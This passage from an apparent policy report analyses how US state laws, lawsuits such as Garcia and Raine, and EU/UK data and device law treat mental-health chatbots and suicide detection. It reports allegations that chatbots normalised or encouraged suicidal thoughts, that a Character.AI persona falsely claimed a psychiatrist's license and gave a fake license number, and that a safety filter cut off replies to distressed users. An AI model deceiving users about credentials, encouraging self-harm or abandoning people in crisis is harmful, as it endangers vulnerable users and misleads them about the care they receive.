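| Wellness app that avoids the word "therapy" | Probably exempt as self-help, but uncertain if a chatbot gives personal advice | Covered only if it has a chatbot that can act as a companion |
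| Companion chatbot | Not covered unless it offers or provides therapy | Covered |
| General-purpose chatbot | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Platform's risk-detection system | Not covered | Not covered |

A wellness app with only recorded meditations and a mood diary is outside both laws. If the company adds a chatbot that asks about the user's week and suggests ways to handle a particular fear, the Illinois Act may apply, because this looks like a service to improve someone's mental health. An exemption from device rules under the FDA's wellness policy would not protect the company, because the product could still count as therapy under state law. In California, coverage would depend on whether the chatbot can meet a user's social needs. It is debatable whether a chatbot that only guides breathing exercises does so, but one that remembers the user and offers sympathy probably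 qualifies.

SB 243 is aimed at companion chatbots. They are normally lawful in Illinois, because companionship isn't therapy. That changes if a company offers a character that introduces itself as a psychologist and starts treating the user's depression. Nevada's law applies to this case even more directly, because it prohibits an AI provider from stating or implying that its system is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor.

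General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most important case because so many people in distress use them. California's exemption for productivity tools covers bots used only for the listed purposes. People use ChatGPT for company and advice as well as for writing code, and it can remember earlier conversations, so OpenAI would probably struggle to rely on the exemption.

Many of the 2025 state laws don't cover generic chatbots like ChatGPT, according to *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, Associated Press, 2025). In Illinois, someone could argue that OpenAI "provides" therapy whenever ChatGPT takes a user through a treatment exercise for depression. But OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as therapy, and a regulator would have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to a search engine.

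Neither law applies to a system like Facebook's. It doesn't converse with users, so it isn't a companion chatbot, and it doesn't offer therapy. Illinois' rule against AI that detects mental states binds licensed therapists, not platforms, so a social media company may still use software to infer the mental states of millions of people and ask the police to visit them. Neither law covers the monitoring software that schools use or cameras that watch for people at risk, either.

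Meta's products show how narrow this coverage is. If a woman in California tells the Meta AI chatbot that she wants to die, SB 243 probably requires the chatbot to refer her to a crisis service, but it doesn't require Meta to do anything if she posts the same words on Facebook.

The two laws also leave out most of the oversight that applies in health care. A company doesn't have to show that its product works before selling it, and no ethics board has to approve its experiments on users. The Illinois Act makes a therapist's records confidential but has no such rule for an app's. Utah goes further by banning the sale of what people type into a mental-health chatbot, though this is much narrower than a therapist's duty of confidentiality. Utah also encourages companies to plan ahead by giving a legal defense to suppliers that file a safety policy with the state.

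### How apps responded

Earkick has changed how it describes its chatbot at least twice. According to Shastri's report, Earkick's chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, said the company at first avoided calling the chatbot a therapist. When users began using the word in their reviews, Earkick adopted it so that the app would appear in searches. In September 2025, after the Illinois and Nevada laws had taken effect, the company dropped therapy and medical terms again, changing the description on its website from "Your empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care."

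Stephan found the Illinois law "very muddy," and Earkick didn't block users there. She said "we're not diagnosing." That may help with a regulator deciding whether the app is a medical device, but it isn't enough to put the app outside the Illinois law, which also counts treating someone or improving their mental health as therapy. The change of wording would help Earkick claim the self-help exemption and comply with Nevada's rule against posing as a therapist, though Nevada separately prohibits systems "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care.

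The change gave users more accurate expectations. This has some value, since a person who thinks they have a counselor may stop looking for one. But it didn't require the company to make the chatbot safer. Stephan said Earkick was never designed for suicide prevention. Users could set up a "panic button" to call someone they trusted, and the chatbot would encourage them to see a therapist if their mental health got worse.

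Ash left the state instead. In a message to people in Illinois who downloaded the app, the company said that "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash while leaving other chatbots "free to cause harm," and urged them to email their legislators. The two companies read the same definition differently, so the law's first visible effect was to remove an app whose maker took the ban seriously, while an app whose maker was unsure about it stayed available.

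### The industry's case

Ash's complaint has some merit. A person in Illinois who can no longer use Ash can still open ChatGPT, and Illinois' Act probably doesn't apply to that conversation. If purpose-built apps are safer than general-purpose chatbots, the law may push people toward the more dangerous option. Nobody has measured whether this happens. The same argument is an equally good reason to regulate general-purpose chatbots, which California has done to a limited extent.

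Other objections concern access to care. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, raised them against both of California's most restrictive bills. In 2025 it opposed AB 1064, which would have limited minors' use of companion chatbots. After Newsom vetoed the bill, TechNet said the bill had threatened access to learning tools, "potentially life-saving medical treatments" and crisis interventions, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*. Newsom worried that the restrictions were broad enough to amount to a total ban for minors, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). Critics also said the bill would have required factually accurate answers and so forced companies and regulators to decide what is true.

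Jacobson, who doesn't represent a trade group, is also worried about access. He wants developers to be much more cautious than they are now, but he told Shastri that the existing system "is really failing folks" and that defending the status quo is a mistake. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws through the National Association of Social Workers, replied that offering a bot to someone with suicidal thoughts because therapists are scarce is "such a privileged position." Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department, argued that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, and that AI cannot truly replicate them.

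Hillman's objection is strongest for people in immediate danger, whom a chatbot alone can't protect, and weaker for someone with moderate depression who faces a six-month wait. Therabot's trial suggests that software could help such a person, at least while staff monitor it. Illinois' Act would prevent a company from offering that software as therapy unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy.

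### Who writes the definitions?

Technology companies have both opposed chatbot laws and worked on their wording. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026), a September 2026 NPR investigation, found that tech companies were trying to write the safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

SB 243 exempts a bot used "only" for productivity and similar purposes. If another state copied the exemption but left out "only," the maker of a general-purpose chatbot could argue that its product is a productivity tool and therefore exempt, even if millions of people confide in it. The bill would still look like a law on companion chatbots, with the same crisis protocol and warnings. New York's law refers to memory and unprompted messages, so a company might avoid it by redesigning a product to lack one of these features.

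SB 243 became more acceptable to the industry as it went through the legislature. A group representing tech companies ultimately supported it, while child-safety advocates backed a different bill, according to KPBS's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* (2025). OpenAI praised Newsom for signing it. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, told the Associated Press in a report carried by Newsday that the law was "heavily watered down after major Big Tech industry pressure" and called it a "Nothing Burger." He is right that the duties are modest, but the law gives injured users a right to sue, which Illinois' stricter-looking Act does not.

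Legislators often accept drafts from outside groups, and companies know things about their products that legislators need to know. The groups behind the therapy laws also have interests. Social workers' lobbyists promoted the bans in Illinois and Nevada, and therapists stand to lose clients to chatbots. A company's draft is a problem if it leaves out the product that most people in distress use, because the resulting law may protect relatively few of them.

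### California's SB 903

California came close to adopting both kinds of law. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, introduced SB 903 in January 2026 to restrict AI in psychotherapy. He said in a California State Senate press release that AI can be a tool for licensed professionals "but it cannot be the professional itself." California already had rules against chatbots that pose as licensed clinicians. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) said that concerns about such chatbots remained despite the recent legislation.

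The bill would have prohibited companies from advertising or claiming to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots, according to a California State Assembly analysis. It would also have restricted the use of AI in screening patients and deciding how urgently they need care, and required consent before AI recorded a session. Finally, it would have divided responsibility between therapists and their employers, which would have mattered to a therapist whose clinic had chosen the software.

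Associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioral health providers sponsored SB 903. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses several of these professions, supported the bill on condition that it be amended (*Bill Analysis*, 2026). The National Union of Healthcare Workers also supported it, and had recently complained to regulators that the health care company Kaiser Permanente used an algorithm to sort mental-health patients (So, 2026, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*).

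TechNet objected most to the rules on screening. Its state director, Robert Boykin, said that every county in California has a shortage of behavioral health workers and that the bill would create a "clinician bottleneck" for software that gets patients into care sooner. His concern is reasonable for forms that sort routine requests, but missing a sign of suicide risk can do the most damage at screening, because a patient whom software ranks as low priority may wait weeks to see a clinician.

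The Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 on August 30, and the Senate approved the final version 40 to 0 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 30, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Both votes were far above the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the record lists no override vote. The legislature's two-year session ended on November 30, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill. California regulates how a companion chatbot responds to a suicidal user and prohibits AI systems from posing as licensed clinicians, but it has no equivalent of Illinois' ban on AI therapy.

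### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override (pre-empt) state laws by passing a statute that conflicts with or explicitly displaces them. It came close to doing so for AI in 2025, but that July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal statute to override many of them, with an exception for child safety laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so companies still have to comply unless Congress acts or a court blocks the law.

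The administration had not softened its position by the fall of 2026. At the end of September, while Newsom was deciding which bills to sign, executives of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale. Moen found no federal statute on AI therapy or mental-health chatbots as of October 25, 2026, and listed the laws of Illinois, Nevada, Utah, Tennessee and Rhode Island as in force.

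If Congress passed a statute like the 2025 order, much would depend on how it defined the child-safety exception. The case for exempting SB 1119 would be strong, since it concerns only minors. SB 243 would be harder to classify, because its rules on breaks and sexual content protect minors but its crisis protocol covers users of every age. The case for exempting Illinois' ban would be the weakest. An adult in crisis could then lose the protection of these state laws while a teenager using the same chatbot kept some of it.

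## Can lawsuits and enforcement after the fact fill the gap?

Even in a state with no chatbot law, a bereaved family can sue the company that made a chatbot, and state officials can enforce older laws on consumer fraud or the practice of medicine. These laws are binding and can apply whether or not the FDA treats the product as a medical device.

| Route | Who usually sues | What they must prove | Main defense |
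|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | An injured user or the family | A defect in the product caused the injury | A chatbot is a service, or its output is protected speech |
| Negligence | An injured user or the family | The company owed the user reasonable care, and its carelessness caused the injury | The company had no such duty, or something else caused the injury |
| Consumer protection | A state attorney general, sometimes customers | The company misled consumers or treated them unfairly | The claims were true, or too vague to mislead anyone |
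| Unlicensed practice | A state licensing authority | Someone without a license practiced a profession or offered to | The character is fictional, and the company tells users so |

### What an injured user has to prove

Product liability developed for goods such as cars and ladders. The injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. A missing warning can also count as a defect.

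Lawyers suing OpenAI have described features of ChatGPT as defects. Their petition, filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), lists a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, a tendency to agree with the user, and round-the-clock availability that can replace human relationships.

OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a software-based service rather than a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Product liability generally doesn't cover services, so if the courts agree with OpenAI, plaintiffs would have to prove negligence. That is harder because US law usually imposes no duty to prevent another person's suicide without a special relationship, such as that between a hospital and its patient. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI was more than a bystander because its software took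 part in the conversation.

Chatbot companies also invoke free speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported that Character.AI argued the First Amendment barred every private injury claim against it. Part of this argument concerns users' right to receive information. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could dictate what chatbots may say about gender or marriage. She compared the lawsuits to a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against selling violent video games to minors.

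The plaintiffs' lawyers in one case replied that speech requires intention and that free-speech rights belong to humans. They cited an appeals court's refusal to consider the free-speech rights of a talking cat (Psychiatric Times, 2026). Branum's worry is reasonable if a legislature tries to control the opinions a chatbot expresses, but it is a weaker objection to a claim that a company failed to test how its software responds to a suicidal child.

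Companies sued over online content often rely on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects them from liability for what other people post. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies. Even social media companies have had trouble using it when plaintiffs attack a platform's design. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge rejected the defense again in November 2025 and sent three cases about young users' mental health to trial.

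Causation may be the hardest part to prove. In California, the family must persuade a jury that the chatbot was more likely than not a substantial factor in the death. The company can point to earlier illness or trouble at school, and courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the legal link to the company's conduct. Even with a full transcript, the jury has to decide what the user would have done without the chatbot.

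### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, Character Technologies, the company's two founders and Google. Her lawyers call it the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. Garcia alleged that his conversations on Character.AI were sexually explicit and harmed his mental health. When he told a chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, it allegedly answered in a way that seemed to normalize or even encourage them, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

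In May 2025, Florida federal judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She accepted that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

The judge was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, and Character Technologies could have raised its free-speech defense again with more evidence. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, therefore overstates the ruling when it presents it as a finding that such output is not protected speech. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

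No higher court will review it in this case, because Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia (Levy, 2026, Associated Press). Character.AI settled several other families' suits that month on undisclosed terms, according to Michigan Public's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI over claims chatbot posed as doctor* (2026). In a joint statement with the families' lawyers, the company said it had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety, including barring users under 18 from its chatbots. Settling spared the families the risk of losing at trial, but it also meant that no jury publicly weighed the evidence.

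### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to the family's law firm, Edelson (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the Raines allege OpenAI had technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm.

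OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the court. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, that he had been at risk before he began using it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the last claim is accurate, a jury could take it as evidence that the crisis referrals worked as designed, but also that OpenAI's software detected many times that he was in danger while the conversations continued.

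No jury has heard these arguments. In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court ordered the Raines' case to proceed together with eleven others, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order paused all twelve cases, including disputes over evidence and over whether the complaints were legally adequate, until a new judge took over.

In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the new judge was still settling which lawyers would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The Tech Justice Law Project and its partners filed four more suits on October 14 and expect them to join the coordinated cases. Coordination should prevent twelve judges from giving conflicting answers on whether ChatGPT is a product, but the Raines, who sued first, now have to wait for the other plaintiffs.

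### Pennsylvania and the psychiatrist "Emilie"

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies over a chatbot that claimed to be a doctor, in a case that involves no death. An investigator from the state's licensing department searched Character.AI for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told it that he felt sad, empty and tired. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), Emilie mentioned depression, offered an assessment, and said that it could judge whether medication might help because this was within its "remit as a Doctor." It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

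Pennsylvania filed its petition on May 1, 2026, accusing the company of practicing medicine without a license and asking the court to stop it. Under the state's Medical Practice Act, "it shall not be necessary to show that any person is individually injured." The state therefore doesn't have to prove that the company caused an injury, which is what makes the families' cases difficult, and it can act before a patient is harmed.

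Character.AI declined to comment on the lawsuit but said that its users create the characters, which are fictional and meant for entertainment. Every chat carries a disclaimer that the character isn't a real person, and the company tells users not to rely on characters for professional advice. The law firm Dechert (2026) describes the resulting defense, which is that someone who was told a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it.

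This defense is good against a customer who wants damages for following bad advice, but weaker against the licensing charge, since the state isn't claiming that anyone relied on Emilie. The better defense is probably that a fictional character doesn't practice medicine, any more than an actor in a hospital drama does. But an actor doesn't assess the viewer's own symptoms. The investigator also asked directly whether Emilie was licensed, and a disclaimer at the edge of the screen may not outweigh a specific false answer to that question.

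The company could also argue that licensing rules restrict speech. A federal appeals court whose territory includes Pennsylvania recently rejected a similar argument. It upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a local license to consult patients there by video, finding that the rule belongs to a centuries-old tradition of regulating medicine, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*. That case involved human doctors, and a state court doesn't have to follow the ruling.

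Suing one company did not stop other companies' chatbots from posing as doctors. In June 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reported that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when prompted in tests. The reporter sometimes had to write a character description to get a doctor, so the tests show what these products permit, not how often users meet a fake psychiatrist.

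A chatbot could also avoid this kind of case by never claiming a license. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports a private suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. If a court agreed, unlicensed-practice law would apply to general-purpose chatbots because of the advice they give. That ruling would also raise the question of where ordinary health information ends and treatment begins, which Illinois' therapy act leaves open.

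### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

Most state actions rely on consumer protection law. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, alleging that the company broke state law by exposing minors to harm (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, 2026). Texas has investigated the company over characters posing as mental-health professionals (Engadget, *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*). In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, naming chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation, according to Rinkerman (2026).

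Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states filed separately, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite chatbot replies that allegedly promoted suicide or failed to discourage it, an age rating of 12 or 13 and over for the app, and safeguards that users could easily get around. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

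Deception is easier to prove than a cause of death. A state can compare a company's public statements with its internal test results and seek penalties and a court order covering all of the company's users in the state. The company can argue that a phrase such as "trustworthy and reliable" is too vague to deceive anyone. Deception cases also create a perverse incentive to promise little about safety, because an attorney general then has fewer statements to challenge.

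The Federal Trade Commission has so far moved more slowly on companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, make money from users' engagement and enforce age limits. The companies have to answer, but the commission used a power meant for studies, so the inquiry can end in a report without a case. The commission's earlier study of data practices at social media and video companies began in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. The commission could use what it learns about chatbots to bring a case under the same general ban on unfair and deceptive practices that it has enforced against companies sharing health data.

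### Compensation, evidence and product changes

Lawsuits can compensate a family, which neither the FDA nor an ethics board would do. They can also force a company to hand over records that no US law requires it to publish. Those records could be valuable because only the companies know how often their software recognizes a suicidal user and what it does next. But judges often keep such records confidential before trial, and a settlement may keep them from ever becoming public.

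Companies have changed their products soon after being sued. OpenAI published a list of planned safeguards on the day the Raines filed their case and introduced alerts to parents a month later. Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers and parental controls in December 2024, while facing its second lawsuit, and barred minors the following fall. The timing suggests the lawsuits contributed to these changes, though they were not the only pressure. The Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry two weeks after the Raines sued, and California was finishing its companion-chatbot law.

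The people best placed to sue are families who have lost a child and found the conversations. Someone whose chats disappeared with a locked phone may have no case, however bad the replies were. These lawsuits also do little for people harmed in less visible ways. A man who stops confiding in anyone after Facebook sends the police to his door would struggle to put a value on that injury and would probably have to identify a duty Facebook owed him. Participants in Koko's experiments could complain that nobody properly asked for their consent, but most would have no injury to show a court.

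A settlement binds only the parties who sign it. Character.AI's ban on minors doesn't restrict its competitors, and a new company can still launch a chatbot with the same design. A verdict would have a wider effect, because insurers, investors and other companies would pay attention. But a jury that finds ChatGPT defective in one conversation doesn't specify how a safe chatbot should respond, and a second jury could disagree. Florida's case and the eight from October put similar claims before nine state courts, which may reach different answers.

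### Could liability discourage companies from helping?

US law generally doesn't require a stranger to rescue anyone, but a person who starts to help can be liable for doing it carelessly. A company that promises to alert parents when a teenager is in danger therefore takes on a legal risk it could avoid by promising nothing. Detecting danger also creates evidence of what the company knew. Edelson has sued OpenAI over a Canadian mass shooting, alleging that its leaders overruled a recommendation to notify the police about the future attacker's conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't alert them, and Altman apologized publicly. A cautious lawyer could conclude from such a case that it is safer for a company not to check conversations for signs of danger.

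The same problem affects small companies that employ clinicians. In the Sona study, clinicians failed to reach most of the people who triggered an alert. If one of those people had died, the family's lawyers would have had a dated record of the warning and the failed calls, which would not exist at a competitor with no clinicians or screening questionnaire.

But companies can also be sued for doing nothing. The Raines are suing OpenAI partly for failing to stop conversations, and a jury can treat a missing safeguard as a design defect. So far OpenAI has responded to litigation by offering more help, including the alerts to parents and trusted contacts. Character.AI responded by shutting teenagers out, which protects them from its chatbots but also takes away whatever comfort they found there. Nobody has measured which response is more common, or whether companies have dropped useful features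 because of legal advice.

Liability may have more effect on how chatbots reply than on whether companies offer them. A chatbot that gives a hotline number and then stops replying is easy to defend in court, while a long, sympathetic conversation gives plaintiffs more to quote. In tests by Rein's team, a safety filter blocked replies to distressed users. There is no evidence that fear of lawsuits led to that filter, but a company worried mainly about transcripts being used in court would have reason to build one like it. Courts could reduce this incentive by also treating it as a defect when a chatbot abandons a user, so that companies would have to justify blocked replies as well as harmful ones.

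## How do the European Union and the United Kingdom treat the same tools?

Lawsuits in the United States mostly begin after someone has died. European law does more before harm occurs, mainly through data protection rules that apply to hospitals, charities and chatbot companies alike. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and the UK kept a nearly identical version after leaving the EU.

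### Health data, whoever holds it

The GDPR prohibits organizations from collecting or using health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. For a consumer app, the usual exception is the user's explicit consent. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" (quoted in Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci et al., 2021, *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems*). Clicking through terms of service, which Koko treated as consent in its crisis test, would not be enough.

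Some of the other exceptions could in theory cover suicide detection. An organization may use health data to save a life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. It may use information that people have clearly chosen to make public. It may also use health data for reasons of substantial public interest, if EU or national law provides for this.

The protection extends to a company's own inferences. In SCL's *Algorithms, Social Media and Mental Health* (2016), the Galway academics Heike Felzmann and Rónán Kennedy argued that ordinary personal data becomes sensitive once someone uses it to make predictions about a person's mental health. People who regularly complain online about dreading work have arguably chosen to reveal how they feel, but hardly anyone chooses to reveal what the timing of their posts or the color filters on their photographs might suggest. The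 EU's Court of Justice took a similarly broad view in 2022, holding that information from which others could deduce a person's sexual orientation has the same special protection as a direct statement of it. European law therefore covers much of what Marks calls emergent medical data.

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million, partly because the company had not identified a legal basis for using people's data.

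### Samaritans Radar

The best-known British case predates the GDPR. On October 29, 2014, Samaritans, a charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched a free Twitter plug-in called Samaritans Radar. It searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for keywords and phrases that might indicate distress. When it found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support.

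The plug-in searched people's tweets without notifying them or asking for their consent. Critics, including many Twitter users with mental health problems, feared that people would censor themselves and lose a supportive community. They also pointed out that bullies could subscribe as easily as friends. Samaritans suspended the plug-in after nine days, apologized, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

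The charity maintained that it was not legally responsible for the data, because it was not the "data controller," the organization that decides why and how to process personal data. It also argued that the tweets were public. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), a data protection blog post, rejected a further defense, that the scanning protected people's vital interests. The law required the processing to be necessary for that purpose, and its author did not see how it could be. Felzmann and Kennedy later made the same point about mood monitoring generally, arguing that wanting to help someone is different from needing to act.

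The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, largely agreed with the critics. In a letter of December 19, 2014, which Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) reproduces in full, it concluded that Samaritans was a data controller, had very probably processed sensitive health data, and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law. The regulator did not accept that public tweets could be used for any purpose. An email from a respected suicide-prevention charity carries much more weight than the tweet it links to, particularly if the person tweeting was not in distress.

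The regulator also treated accuracy as a question of fairness. It cited media reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, and doubted whether a system with such a low success rate could process people's data fairly. Samaritans had tested the plug-in on many people, but most of them had some connection to the project. HIPAA has no equivalent fairness test. If regulators applied this reasoning to platforms, a company would have to know its error rate to defend its system, but Facebook often did not learn how its wellness checks ended.

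The regulator imposed no penalty in its letter and noted that nobody had complained of actual damage. Public criticism had stopped the plug-in six weeks earlier, so the case shows more about how the law applied than about how well regulators enforced it.

### Why Facebook left the EU out

In November 2017 Facebook announced that it was extending its suicide detection beyond the United States, "except in the EU at present." Facebook executive Guy Rosen said the exclusion was due to sensitivities that he declined to discuss, according to Fortune (2017). VICE News' *Facebook legally can't roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe* attributed it to the need for express consent from each of the company's 250 million users there.

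The GDPR did not yet apply in 2017, and Facebook kept the algorithm out of the EU before any regulator had publicly ruled on it. The record therefore doesn't support the claim, which Celedonia and colleagues also make, that the EU "banned" the algorithm because the GDPR requires specific consent.

In early 2019, Facebook asked Ireland's Data Protection Commission about expanding the system. The commission leads oversight of the company's compliance because Facebook's European headquarters are in Dublin. According to the commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), Facebook planned to notify police and voluntary organizations about users at risk, and relied on the public-interest exception rather than consent. The commission questioned the legal basis and the safeguards, and suggested that Facebook first consult public health authorities across Europe. That consultation slowed during the pandemic.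 Helen Dixon, the commissioner at the time, told The Journal that Facebook seemed satisfied to do the extra work (*'Needed further thinking': DPC paused Facebook's plan*).

In late 2020 Facebook proposed using the software only to enforce its content rules, and the Data Protection Commission raised no significant concerns. From November the software could make posts about suicide and self-harm less visible in the EU, and could delete posts if it rated them very likely to break the rules. But it could not send posts to a human reviewer, as Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, explained in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (2020).

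This compromise spared Europeans police visits prompted by software. But it also meant that software could remove a suicidal person's post, and with it the chance that a friend would reply, while nobody at the company could read the post and offer help unless they learned of it another way. Mosseri reported that the software had found more than 80% of the US accounts that the company referred to local organizations and emergency services between August and October 2020. That figure suggests that the EU went without many referrals, but it doesn't show how many of the people involved were in danger.

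The UK took a different course under almost the same law. In April 2022, after talks with the health department and the data protection regulator, Meta began sending flagged UK posts to its reviewers, who can call emergency services. Neither Meta nor the government published the legal reasoning behind Mosseri's announcement, but one explanation is that the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lists safeguarding people at risk among the public interests that can justify using health data without consent. If so, EU countries could probably allow this by passing similar laws, without changing the GDPR.

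Chatbots will raise the question again. Meta introduced alerts in the US, UK, Australia and Canada that tell parents about teenagers' conversations with Meta AI, and in July 2026 it promised to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. In the EU, it would need a legal basis for telling parents what a conversation suggests about a teenager's mental health. The emergency calls that Meta is developing would raise the same problem that stopped Facebook in 2019.

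### Medical purpose in EU device law

The GDPR governs what a company does with a conversation, but the quality of the chatbot's advice is mainly a matter for the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. Under that regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting, monitoring, treating or alleviating a disease. The preamble excludes software for lifestyle and well-being.

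A device's risk class determines how much scrutiny it gets. Makers of most class I devices, the lowest-risk group, certify their own products. Devices in higher classes need approval from a "notified body," an independent organization that governments authorize to inspect devices. Rule 11 of the regulation sets the class for much medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could seriously harm someone's health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

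Gennari and Palmieri (2026) conclude in *AI Companions for Mental Health* that a companion chatbot sold as a medical device would be in class III if its maker could not rule out a death. The maker would then need approval from a notified body and would have to submit a safety report every year. On their reading, a chatbot for depressed people could hardly avoid class III. A company can avoid these requirements by selling much the same chatbot for companionship, so European companies have the same reason as American ones to keep medical words out of their advertising.

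Gennari and Palmieri find that the maker's stated purpose decides doubtful cases in both the EU and the United States. They trace the EU position to two Court of Justice rulings. In *Brain Products* (2012), the court held that a system for recording brain activity was not a medical device if its maker did not intend it for medical use. In *Snitem* (2017), it classed software that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations as a medical device, because that purpose is medical.

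The Austrian law firm DORDA disagrees with Gennari and Palmieri. Its *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI* argues that a chatbot that analyzes symptoms or influences treatment is a device "regardless of how it is marketed." That is correct when a maker merely adds a disclaimer, but the regulation defines intended purpose by what the maker states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in its clinical evaluation. This definition supports Gennari and Palmieri's reading. It also gives makers slightly more control over whether their product counts as a device than US law does, because the FDA may consider a product's design and known use as well.

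Gennari and Palmieri want regulators to consider function as well. They propose five signs that a chatbot needs health-related scrutiny:

- It gives tailored guidance to people who mention distress, trauma or self-harm.
- It uses techniques that resemble counseling.
- It remembers users and adapts to them.
- Its makers can foresee that people will rely on it in place of care.
- Vulnerable people use it or are likely to.

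The Court of Justice could adopt this approach without new legislation if a national court asked it to, but the judges would have to depart from the regulation's definition of intended purpose. The test's threshold is also a problem, because ChatGPT shows all five signs. Gennari and Palmieri accept that not every companion chatbot should be a medical device, but they call the signs "converging indicators" and do not say how many are enough.

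In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices from one list in the EU's AI Act to another. The EU had not adopted it when Gennari and Palmieri finished their article in the spring. The move seems more likely to spare makers of AI devices two overlapping procedures than to require both, because the AI Act applies only a few of its provisions directly to products on the second list and leaves the rest to each product's own legislation. Gennari and Palmieri, however, expect that makers would have to complete both. According to DORDA, the Commission also wants to match the classification of software more closely to clinical risk. Neither change would cause a chatbot sold as a companion to be classified as a medical device.

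### What the AI Act adds

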